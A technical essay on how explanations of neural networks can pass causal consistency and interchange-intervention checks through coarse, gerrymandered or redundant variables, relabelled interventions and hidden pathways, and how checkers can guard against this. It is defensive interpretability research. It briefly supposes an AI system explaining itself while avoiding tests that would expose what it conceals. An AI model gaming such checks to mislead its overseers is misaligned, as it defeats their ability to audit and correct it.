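# Gaming Causal Consistency Checks Through the Choice of Explanatory Variables

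## What a causal consistency check tests

A causal consistency check tests an explanation of a complicated system. The explanation is a simpler model, such as a three-line algorithm that supposedly captures what a neural network does. A tester changes something inside the system and sees whether the model predicts the result. These checks are common in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms neural networks have learned, but the underlying theory applies equally to gases, brains and blood chemistry.

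Intervening matters because two systems can give identical answers for different reasons, and changing their internals can often reveal the difference when comparing answers cannot. The method's weak point is that whoever writes the explanation usually also chooses its variables, and the result depends heavily on that choice. An explanation with badly chosen variables can pass every test and still hide what drives the system's behaviour or put it in the wrong place.

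### Models and maps

A *causal model* is a set of variables with equations that describe how each one depends on the others. An *intervention* sets a variable to some value from outside, overriding its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. Removing one bulb is an intervention. Whatever normally determines whether that bulb shines no longer matters, but the light in the room still depends on the other bulb and the window. Their definition of a causal model also includes a list of allowed interventions. The list for the room is short because they assume nobody can reach the switch, so one can remove bulbs but not turn them on.

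A check needs two causal models. The *low-level model* describes the system in detail, and the *high-level model* is a simpler model proposed as its explanation. Because the two models have different variables, comparing them requires two translations. The *state map*, τ, turns a complete low-level state into values of the high-level variables. For example, it might turn the motions of all the molecules in a gas into a temperature and a pressure. The *intervention map*, ω, matches a low-level intervention to the high-level intervention it counts as. For example, speeding up the molecules in a certain way counts as raising the temperature.

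### The consistency condition

Two routes now lead from a low-level intervention to a high-level outcome, as Beckers and Halpern explain in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). One can intervene on the detailed system, let it run, and translate the outcome upward. Or one can translate the intervention upward first and carry it out on the simple model. Rubenstein and colleagues require both routes to end in the same place for every intervention on the list. Their models contain random noise, so the things that must match are probability distributions:

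$$P^{\,i}_{\tau(X)} = P^{\,\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}_{Y} \quad \text{for every allowed low-level intervention } i$$

On the left is the distribution of the low-level state X after intervention i, translated upward by τ. On the right is the distribution that the high-level model gives for its own variables Y after the matching intervention ω(i). For systems without randomness, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the same idea more simply:

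$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here Lᵢ is the low-level model after the intervention, H is the high-level model, and Run gives the values that all the variables then take. When the condition holds, H is an *exact transformation* of L.

The definition also places two requirements on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that the explanation includes no intervention that is impossible to carry out. ω must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention consists of another plus something extra, their high-level counterparts must stand in the same relation. Rubenstein and colleagues show what can happen without this second requirement. In their example, one variable equals minus another in the untouched system, and the explanation tracks only their sum, which is therefore always zero unless someone intervenes. A high-level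 model in which the sum varies at random can still match all the distributions if ω maps leaving the system alone to "set the sum to zero" and fixing one of the variables to "do nothing". The equation then holds for each intervention on the list, but the model has swapped intervening with doing nothing, which the order requirement forbids.

The condition does rule out some bad variables. Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and trials that changed it through diet reached contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so no single equation for the total's effect on heart disease can be correct for both. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that anyone reasoning about the causes of heart disease has to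 treat LDL and HDL separately.

The condition does not rank the variables that pass, and its authors acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a system. Beckers and Halpern think it also accepts pairs of models that differ in important ways, and they propose a series of stricter definitions. The one most used for neural networks is *constructive abstraction*. It sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, here called *cells*, and the value of each high-level variable depends on only one cell. Low-level variables that the explanation ignores go into a separate cell.

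### A lending system

A small example makes it possible to do all this by hand. A lending system takes three yes-or-no inputs: A is 1 if the applicant has a sufficient income, B is 1 if the applicant has sufficient savings, and Z is 1 if the applicant lives in a favoured postcode. The system approves the loan, Y = 1, according to the rule

Y = (A and B) or Z.

Five of the eight possible inputs lead to approval: the four with the right postcode (Z = 1), and the one with the wrong postcode but both income and savings. An auditor would want to know that the right postcode is enough by itself for approval.

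An honest explanation introduces one new variable, M = (A and B), and keeps the postcode separate, so that Y = M or Z. The cell for M contains A and B, and the state map copies Z and Y unchanged. The intervention map translates setting A and B into setting M to 1 if both values are 1 and to 0 otherwise. The condition holds because, when A, B and Z are set to any values a, b and z, the system and the explanation both give the decision (a and b) or z. M does not distinguish an applicant with income and no savings from one with savings and no income, but this loss of detail is harmless for the auditor's purposes because both applicants get the same decision in any given postcode.

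The usual test of such an explanation copies a value from one case into another. Suppose the *base* input is (1,1,0), an applicant with income and savings outside the favoured postcode, and the *source* input is (0,1,0), an applicant with savings only. The base applicant has M = 1 and gets the loan, while the source applicant has M = 0. The test gives the base case the source's value of M and leaves everything else unchanged. In the detailed system, this means copying A = 0 and B = 1 from the source while keeping Z = 0, so the rule gives (0 and 1) or 0, which is 0. The explanation gives the same result, because M = 0 and Z = 0 give Y = 0.

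The explanation and the system also agree on a changed decision. Of the 64 ways to pair a base with a source, swapping M changes the decision in only 12. Suppose someone matched M to a component that had no influence on lending. Every swap would leave the base decision unchanged, and the system would still do what the explanation predicts in the other 52 cases. This worthless match would score 81%, so a raw score means little unless it is compared with what a bad explanation would score.

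### From causal models to neural networks

When the system is a neural network, the low-level variables are the activations of its neurons, and the weights determine the equations. Researchers can read and overwrite all of them, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) write down a causal model that might explain the network's behaviour, look for places in the network that could hold the model's variables, and test each match by swapping activations between inputs as above. They call the swap an *interchange intervention*; other researchers call it activation patching.

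Geiger and colleagues illustrate the check with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at a particular location, and then adds z. To test this, one runs the network on (1,2,3) but replaces the activations at that location with the ones that (4,5,6) produces there. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. This is a stricter test than *probing*, which trains a small classifier to read a quantity off the activations. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output.

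*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of these tests in which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For a single swapped variable it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbf{1}\{\,N_s(b) = H_s(b)\,\}$$

where n is the number of possible inputs, N with subscript s is the network's output on base b after the swap from source s, H is the high-level model's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracketed term is 1 when they agree and 0 when they do not. The number of tests grows quickly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, work through a toy task with 81 inputs, for which there are 6,561 ways to swap one variable and 531,441 ways to swap two variables from two different sources. On anything larger, researchers sample.

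A perfect IIA over all the tests is therefore a narrow version of the consistency condition. It covers only activations that some actual input produces, and it compares only final outputs. Geiger and colleagues say explicitly that they stipulate the intermediate part of the state map. When an input produces activations at the chosen location, they assign those activations the value that the high-level model computes for that input. The tests can show that this assignment conflicts with how the network behaves, but not that the variable is named accurately.

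### Learning where a variable is

Finding the location is hard because networks often spread one quantity over many neurons and use one neuron for several quantities. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes whether both inputs are true. The first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron's value depends on both inputs. The network answers "true" when the two values sum to more than 1.8.

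An explanation might say that the first neuron holds the first input. We can test this with (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. If the explanation is right, swapping in the first neuron's source value should act like changing the input to (1,1), and the network should answer "true". But the first neuron's source value is 0.60 and the second neuron keeps its base value of 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is too low, so the network answers "false" and the explanation fails. If we instead rotate the axes back by 20 degrees before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly the first input. When we rotate the swapped activations forward again, they sum to 1.88 and the network answers "true", as the explanation predicts, and all the other tests also pass under this description.

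Both attempts use the same network and the same algorithm. Only the low-level variables differ, and changing them changes the result. Geiger and colleagues regard the original failure as spurious because treating single neurons as the natural units was an arbitrary choice. That seems right for this network, but the same reasoning gives anyone with a failing explanation an excuse to keep looking for variables that make it pass.

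*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) automates the search for the parts of a network's activations that correspond to the high-level model's variables. It applies an *alignment map*, an invertible re-encoding of the activations, before dividing them into cells. In the original version, the map is a rotation. DAS freezes both the network and the high-level model, makes interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the high-level model's prediction. Part of the rotated space is assigned to no variable, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this part as the place for activity that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

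DAS trains on a smoothed form of the score that later decides whether the explanation passes. How much this matters depends on how much freedom the search has. Geiger and colleagues tested a network that had learned to say whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, both equal or both unequal. One explanation is that the network checks each pair and then compares the results. For this explanation, a search over groups of neurons reached an IIA of 0.60, and DAS reached 1.00. A rival explanation, in which the network keeps a copy of the first object until the final step, never scored above 0.55 even with DAS, although that algorithm also solves the task. The same researchers ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It gained nothing in small networks, but the score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They took this as a sign that DAS cannot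 build new behaviour out of random structure, though the results for the large networks support that conclusion poorly. DAS also searches only over rotations, which are a limited class of maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task if the alignment map may be any invertible function.

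*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method so that the optimiser also learns how many dimensions each variable occupies, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say whether a price lay between two bounds. The paper tested four high-level models, all of which always give the right answer. One checks the price against the lower bound as a separate step, and another checks it against both bounds. These two reached an IIA at or above 0.85, Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. The other two, which use the midpoint of the range or the range as a single unit, peaked at around 0.72. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, the scores were about 0.50 for the two successful models and 0.60 for the two unsuccessful ones, so 0.72 is only about 0.12 above its baseline. The check still did not decide between the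 two successful models, although one has fewer variables than the other.

### Who chooses the variables, and what counts as gaming

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where", which means deciding on an algorithm first and then searching the network for a place where it might be implemented. Both steps involve choosing variables, and different parties can make the choices. A researcher may propose the high-level model, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2021 with candidates from linguistics and cognitive science. An optimiser may choose the low-level variables, which it did in the Alpaca experiment by adjusting a rotation matrix with 16.8 million entries. An AI system might also explain itself by writing both a simple model of its own decision-making and the maps that connect the model to its activations.

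The *explainer* is the person or system that proposes the high-level model, and the *checker* is the one that tests it. In most published work the same people do both. The rules of the check determine which variables the explainer may use, and these are called *admissible*. Geiger and colleagues treat whether a system implements an algorithm as relative to such a rule, because the answer depends on which re-encodings one allows.

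*Gaming* a causal consistency check means passing it through the choice of variables without conveying the causal facts that the check was meant to secure. Which facts those are depends on the question being asked. For the lending system, an auditor wants to know whether postcode alone can decide an application. An explanation that passes without revealing this has gamed the check, even if its predictions are accurate.

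A wrong explanation can pass the check without anyone intending it, as Geiger and colleagues found in their own results. They had a language model judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a perfect match, an IIA of 1.00, for a variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then searched inside the matching part of the network and found that it split almost perfectly into two pieces, one for each word. The network was storing the two words there and had not yet computed the relation between them. The explanation had passed even though it was wrong about what the network computes at that point, and the researchers found the error only because they ran a further test. Optimising only for the score gives no incentive to run such a test, and an AI system with something to conceal would have a reason to avoid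 it.

Three kinds of variable can let a misleading explanation pass a causal consistency check. A *coarse* variable lumps together low-level states whose differences matter to the question. For example, a single variable for "qualifies for a loan" might combine income, savings and postcode. A *gerrymandered* variable groups or mixes low-level states artificially, so that the pattern the explainer wants appears in a system that does not otherwise have it. A *redundant* variable duplicates, overlaps with or adds nothing to the others, and can make an explanation look more detailed than it is or credit the wrong part of the system.

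## Settling which interventions count

A causal consistency check requires choosing, before any test, which interventions to include and which high-level intervention each one counts as. Rubenstein and colleagues leave both choices open, so an explainer who controls either one can pass with a model unrelated to the system. Beckers and Halpern gave an example of each loophole and a stricter definition to exclude it. Much of the later theory still builds on their definitions, according to *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025).

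### Too few interventions

The shortest possible list contains only the *empty intervention*, which means leaving the system alone. With this list, two unrelated causal models are exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible set of starting conditions, so that each always ends up in a single state. The state map can send every state of one model to the state that the other always reaches, which makes the translated outcome match. The same method works in the other direction.

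An explainer could use this trick to offer a thermostat as an explanation of the lending system. The thermostat has two variables, C (1 if the room is cold) and H (1 if the heater is on), with H = C. It passes the consistency check if the only test case is one applicant and the state map translates every state of the lending system as "cold room, heater on".

Beckers and Halpern point out that a high-level model can behave in any way at all in situations that have zero probability. They therefore require consistency for all distributions. Whatever probabilities one gives to the low-level starting conditions, some distribution over the high-level starting conditions must make the outcomes match. They call a model that meets this requirement a *uniform transformation*, and they prove that one can check it without any probabilities. There only has to be a fixed translation of starting conditions,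 τ_U, such that for every starting condition u and every allowed intervention i

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i, u)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}, \tau_U(u))$$

For the lending system, u is the applicant, so the checker has to go through all eight kinds of applicant instead of one.

Beckers and Halpern write that their two unrelated models now fail, but the models can still pass with the state map they chose. That map translates every low-level state as "cold room, heater on", so it passes for eight applicants as well as for one, provided that τ_U always puts the thermostat in a cold room. The new requirement rules out maps that fit one case but not others. To exclude the constant map, the checker must also require the state map to be *surjective*, meaning that every high-level state is the translation of at least one low-level state. Beckers and Halpern introduce that requirement later, for a different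 example.

The thermostat model can pass the check even with a surjective map if the empty intervention is the only one on the list. The map can set C equal to A, the applicant's income, and set H equal to A when the decision Y follows the lending rule and to the opposite value when Y breaks it. All four thermostat states then have low-level counterparts. Without intervention, the system always follows the lending rule, so the heater is on exactly when the room is cold, for every applicant.

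An intervention exposes the trick. Suppose we force approval for an applicant with income, no savings and the wrong postcode. The rule would have refused this applicant, so the state map now gives a cold room with the heater off. Matching forced approval to switching the heater off would fit this case, but forcing approval for an applicant with both income and savings leaves the heater on, so no single matching of interventions works for both applicants.

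### Relabelled interventions

A longer list helps only if the explainer cannot freely decide what each item counts as. Beckers and Halpern show this using two models with the same two variables, X₁ and X₂, which we can think of as a switch and a lamp. In the connected model, X₂ = X₁, so the switch controls the lamp. In the disconnected model, X₂ = U₂, where U₂ is an outside factor, so the switch has no effect on the lamp.

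Suppose the connected model's list contains only setting the switch, and the disconnected model's list contains only setting the switch and the lamp to the same value. The state map leaves all values as they are. If setting the switch in one model counts as setting both variables in the other, the two models always give the same result, with the switch and lamp both on or both off. Each is then a uniform transformation of the other, although the switch controls the lamp in only one of them. Adding the empty intervention to both lists would stop the connected model from explaining the disconnected one, in which the lamp can be on while the switch is off, but the disconnected model would still explain the connected one.

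Experimenters can make the same move without noticing. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an example in which Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same. Omar tries something that changes both distributions, and Sofia replies that he hasn't set B to 5. He tries again and gets B = 5 but also A = 1, and she objects that he has intervened on A as well. On the third attempt, B is 5 and the distribution of A is unchanged, and Sofia says she was right.

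Sofia accepts an action as the intervention only if her prediction comes true, so nothing Omar does can prove her wrong. He would have got the same confirmation if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this reading of "intervention", every causal model that fits the passive observations also passes every interventional test. They also prove that four requirements that seem reasonable individually together imply this circular reading. They describe five readings that avoid the circularity, and conclude that an experiment can refute a causal model only given an assumption about which actions count as which interventions.

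DAS comes uncomfortably close to Sofia's rule, because it chooses which directions count as the variable according to whether replacing them makes the predictions come true. It avoids being fully circular because researchers can fix the directions and then score them on new pairs of inputs, where the predictions may fail.

Beckers and Halpern take the choice away from the explainer by deriving the intervention map from the state map. Start with a low-level intervention that sets some variables X to values x. Collect every complete low-level state in which X has those values, including states that the system would never reach by itself, and translate all of them upward. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which some variables Y have values y, the intervention counts as setting Y to y:

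$$\omega_\tau(X \leftarrow x) = (Y \leftarrow y) \quad \text{if} \quad \tau(\{\text{states with } X = x\}) = \{\text{states with } Y = y\}$$

The *induced intervention map* is the derived function that matches low-level interventions to high-level settings. If no high-level setting fits an intervention, it has no counterpart and is left out of the check. In one of their examples, the high-level model records only the vote totals of three groups of 33 people. Fixing one person's vote in favour leaves that group's total anywhere from 1 to 33. No setting of the total corresponds to that range, so this intervention is left out.

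For the switch and the lamp, setting X₁ to 1 leaves two possible states, one with the lamp on and one with it off. These are exactly the states with X₁ = 1 in the other model, so the intervention counts as setting X₁ and nothing else. U₂ then determines whether the lamp is on in the disconnected model, while the intervention turns it on in the connected model, so the check fails, as it should.

### Invented behaviour

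Even with a well-behaved intervention map, an explainer can add things that the system does not have. Beckers and Halpern take an arbitrary model and add a variable X* that influences every other variable. When X* = 1, all the original equations hold. When X* = 0, the variables behave in any way one likes. The state map copies the original variables and always sets X* = 1, and the list of interventions stays the same. The enlarged model passes for every distribution because X* is never 0 in any test.

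An explanation of the lending system might include a human-review variable that, when on, makes the decision depend only on income and savings. If the state map always sets this variable to off, the explanation predicts every test correctly. An auditor may then believe that the lender can switch off the effect of postcode, although the system contains no such switch.

The remedy is to require a surjective state map, as in the thermostat example. The explanation then fails because no state of the lending system translates to "human review on". Beckers and Halpern also require τ_U to be surjective, which means that every starting condition of the high-level model must match one in the low-level model. An explainer therefore cannot assign "human review on" only to states that the system never enters. Without intervention, the system must enter a state with that label when deciding some actual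 applicant's case.

### How strict the rule should be

Beckers and Halpern combine these repairs into a definition. A high-level model is a *τ-abstraction* of a low-level model if the state map is surjective, a surjective τ_U satisfies the equation above for every allowed intervention, and the high-level list contains exactly the interventions that the induced map produces from the low-level list. The low-level list can still be chosen freely, so the thermostat with its cleverly built state map is still a τ-abstraction of the lending system if that list contains only the empty intervention.

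A *strong abstraction* removes that freedom. The low-level list must include every intervention that has a counterpart under the induced map, and together these must map to every possible intervention on the high-level variables. This excludes explanations whose variables nobody can set independently. Constructive abstraction adds the explicit requirement that each high-level variable correspond to its own separate part of the system, called a cell.

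Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves this when both models and the state map are linear and no causal paths cancel each other out, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. A checker who wants each variable to have a separate cell should therefore require this explicitly. Even then, the explainer can choose how to compute a variable from its cell, which leaves room for coarse and artificial groupings.

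Using the strictest definition everywhere would reject some good explanations. Physicists often describe a falling object by its kinetic energy K = ½mv² and its potential energy P = 9.81mh, where m is its mass, v its velocity and h its height. Beckers and Halpern show that this description is not a strong abstraction of a model with mass, velocity and height as separate variables. Setting the mass to a positive value leaves every pair of energies possible, because velocity and height can still vary. Under the induced map, setting the mass therefore corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level model. But if the object starts with m = v = h = 1, setting the mass to 2 raises the kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 and the potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62. The high-level model predicts no change, so the check fails.

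The honest explanation of the lending system has the same problem. Setting A to 1 leaves M = (A and B) free to be 0 or 1, so the induced map treats this intervention as doing nothing. But for an applicant with savings, no income and the wrong postcode, setting A to 1 changes M from 0 to 1 and turns a refusal into an approval. The explanation therefore fails the definition of strong abstraction, read literally, even though it contains everything the auditor needs to know.

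For the energy example, Beckers and Halpern allow only the empty intervention and interventions that set mass, velocity and height together, which makes the description a τ-abstraction. Allowing A and B to be set only together fixes the lending explanation in the same way. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, arrive at this restriction by reversing the direction of the matching. They start with the high-level variables to be set, look up their cells, and set every low-level variable in those cells. Under this reading, setting income without savings does not count as a test of M. The lending explanation then qualifies as a constructive abstraction, but the energy description still does not, because mass affects both energies and so cannot belong to only one cell.

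If the list leaves out interventions on mass alone, no test can reveal that one variable drives both energies. This omission matters if we are asking what mass does, but not if we are asking only how energy behaves. A lender could likewise propose dropping all interventions on postcode. An explainer who asks to remove an intervention must therefore give a reason, and "it sets only part of a cell" is a good reason only if nobody is asking about that part.

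Lorenz and Tull report that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation. They also propose a stricter definition, in which each equation of the high-level model must match its own part of the low-level model, but they leave open how often ordinary explanations would satisfy it. For most audits, it seems sensible to use separate cells and intervene on whole cells by default, and to add interventions on single low-level variables when the question concerns those variables.

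Neural network studies rarely require exact consistency. They report a score that depends on how often each intervention comes up. Geiger and colleagues include a probability distribution over interventions in their definition of interchange intervention accuracy, and they note that the score reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. In the lending system, matching M to an idle component scored 81% over all pairs, but it scores 100% over the eight pairs in which the base and source are the same and 0% over the 12 in which swapping M changes the decision. An explainer who chooses how to sample the pairs can get any of these scores from the same worthless explanation.

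### States a network never reaches by itself

An interchange intervention mixes activations from different inputs, and the network might never produce that combination by itself. If so, we may learn little from the result about how the network normally works.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues, calls such activations *divergent* and shows that they are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Copying the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point into the topmost point gives a new point at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The paper proves that boxes aligned with the coordinate axes are the only convex shapes for which copying coordinates between points never produces a point outside the shape.

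The same study measured divergence under three common methods. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers added the average difference between two conditions to the activations, using 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer. In the same model, they replaced 2,000 activation vectors with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. They also applied DAS to 1,000 vectors in the setting of the earlier Alpaca experiment. They measured divergence by earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one cloud of points into another. Under all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

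Divergence is harmless when it lies in directions that don't affect the rest of the network. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing downstream. More generally, a change is harmless to a claim about the network's output if the later layers give the same output with and without it on every input the claim covers. It may still matter to a claim about what happens inside one of those layers.

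The harmful kind can produce the right answer through a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that no natural input uses. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that adds the outputs of three hidden units and answers "A" if the sum is above zero. Each unit outputs zero unless it receives a positive total. Inputs of class A activate the first unit or the second, inputs of class B activate neither, and the third unit outputs zero for all of them. The experimenter tries to turn a B into an A by adding the average difference between the classes. For one of the two B inputs, this raises the first unit to 0.25, as a natural A would. For the other, it activates only the third unit, at 0.5. The network answers "A" both times, so the experimenter records two successes, even though the second used a hidden pathway.

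Divergence can also have effects that show up only later. In an extended version of this network, the answer also depends on another quantity from the context. The patched network still answers "A" while that quantity is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it gives a third answer, "C", which the unpatched network would not give for the same context. An experimenter who tests only low values would miss this change.

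Grant and colleagues propose reducing divergence while the alignment is being learned. For each intervention, they average natural activations that have the variable values the patched activation should have, and penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In the Alpaca setting, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, they applied the penalty only to the directions that carry the causal variables, and used it in place of the usual DAS objective. The distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed at about 0.998. Across 30 training runs, alignments with more divergence were less accurate on unfamiliar classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike and does not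 guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

A simple rule would be for the checker to discard interventions that land too far from the natural activations. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether this rule works by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. No test prompt activated the pathways, so the models' normal behaviour stayed the same. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see exactly which interventions had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

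Distance was a poor guide to which successful interventions were misleading. Liu and Chen compared successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway with successful ones that did not, and measured how often the first kind lay further from the natural activations. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to lie closer to the natural activations. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task.

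Liu and Chen use a better test, which forces each neuron further on in the network back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version that compares combinations of activity helped in most of those cases, but not all.

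These results matter most when an optimiser chooses the variables. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained on models whose planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes got more than half of their decision margin from those pathways. DAS often succeeded even when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions that carried the information. In GPT-2, the smallest of the models, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, but it did not fix the problem when DAS was barred from the informative directions.

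Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't show how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the barred DAS successes on the "is" or "are" task relied on such neurons when the intervention was at the final token. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring, but the test can miss pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

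Current tools and reports still rely on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the reward models used in training AI systems, flags an altered activation if it lies more than two standard units from the natural average. It then labels the change pernicious if it has at least 10% of the original effect. An intervention on a variable that really matters would also be expected to have a large effect, so the label does not distinguish such an intervention from a pernicious one. Liu and Chen found that this type of distance scored from 0.32 to 0.82 across settings.

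*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives a more useful example. It reports that its interventions changed the length of the activations by a factor of 0.91 to 1.10, against a natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. It also made the same interventions at a neighbouring position in the text, where they disturbed the activations about as much but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. This comparison makes general disruption an unlikely explanation for the effect, which a distance measurement alone could not do.

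### Fixing the interventions in advance

A checker can settle most of these matters before the first scored test:

1. Start from the question and write down the interventions that would answer it. For the lending system, these include changing the postcode while holding income and savings fixed. Add the empty intervention and cover every kind of starting condition.
2. Obtain the state map and the cells from the explainer. Confirm that every high-level state and starting condition has a low-level counterpart, then derive the intervention map from the state map.
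3. Look through the low-level interventions that the derived map counts as doing nothing or leaves out. Test those that bear on the question, and publish the rest with a reason for excluding each one.
4. Choose how to sample the tests, and keep the exact selection from the explainer. Report the score separately for tests in which the explanation predicts a changed outcome.
5. For a neural network, collect a sample of natural activations and choose a control location. Report how far the interventions move the activations, and how much of each decision survives when later neurons return to their natural range.
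6. Write down what would show that an intervention was carried out incorrectly, without reference to the predicted outcome. Count every other failed prediction against the explanation. If an optimiser learned the variables, score them only on pairs of inputs that it has not seen.

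## Measuring how many rival explanations would pass

Even if the interventions are fixed in advance, an explainer can try many explanations and present the most convenient one that passes. Suppose one wrong explanation in a hundred passes a check. If someone commits to one explanation before testing and it passes, that is good evidence for it. But an explainer who tries a hundred wrong explanations has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, if the attempts are independent), and the checker sees the same perfect score in both cases.

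Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for each parameter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standards. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A rough description and a detailed description of the same process therefore don't count as rivals.

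The lending system approves applicants (Y) who have either both income (A) and savings (B) or the right postcode (Z), so Y = (A and B) or Z. We can count the rival explanations by hand. We consider every explanation that computes one yes-or-no variable M from two or three of these inputs, then computes Y from M and any remaining input. An explanation passes if some rule for Y makes its predictions correct for every intervention on whole cells.

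| Inputs combined into M | Ways to compute M | Ways that pass | Shows that postcode alone is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16 | 2 | Yes |
| A and Z | 16 | 0 | – |
| B and Z | 16 | 0 | – |
| A, B and Z | 256 | 2 | No |

Of the 304 candidates, 4 pass, or about 1.3%. The two in the first row are M = (A and B) and its opposite, which are the same explanation with the values 0 and 1 swapped. The two in the last row are "qualifies for a loan" and its opposite. No candidate that combines the postcode with only income or only savings passes, because M would have to separate three groups of applicants (those certain to be approved, those certain to be refused and those whose result depends on the remaining input), and a yes-or-no variable has only two values.

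The pass rate is low, but of the two distinct explanations that pass, one shows the auditor that the right postcode is enough for approval and the other hides it. A checker therefore needs to know both how many explanations pass and whether they agree on the auditor's question.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues did this count for neural networks small enough to search completely. Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched for explanations in two ways.

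The circuit-first search looks for a location and then interprets it. The researchers listed the network's possible *circuits*, subnetworks that connect the inputs to the output, ran each one by itself, and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to label every neuron in each remaining circuit, layer by layer, with a logic gate such as AND or OR. A label was acceptable if some cut-off on the neuron's activation separated the cases where the gate gives 1 from those where it gives 0. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 acceptable labellings each, or more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

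The algorithm-first search starts with a logical formula for XOR and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. The researchers checked each placement with the interchange test from earlier and accepted only an IIA of 1.00 over all pairs of inputs. They tried just two formulas on the network and found 159 placements with a perfect score, including at least one for each formula.

Some of these rivals are nearly the same, so the totals overstate how many distinct explanations passed. For another network of the same size, the researchers list all 12 placements that passed, which come from 4 of the 56 formulas they tried. One formula is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Another is "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", which uses the same neurons and is the first formula with its intermediate values negated. An auditor would probably treat these two as one explanation. Several explanations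 remain after merging such duplicates, because "A or B" can sit in either of two neurons in the first hidden layer, and the other two formulas add an intermediate step in the second layer.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit labelling. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network.

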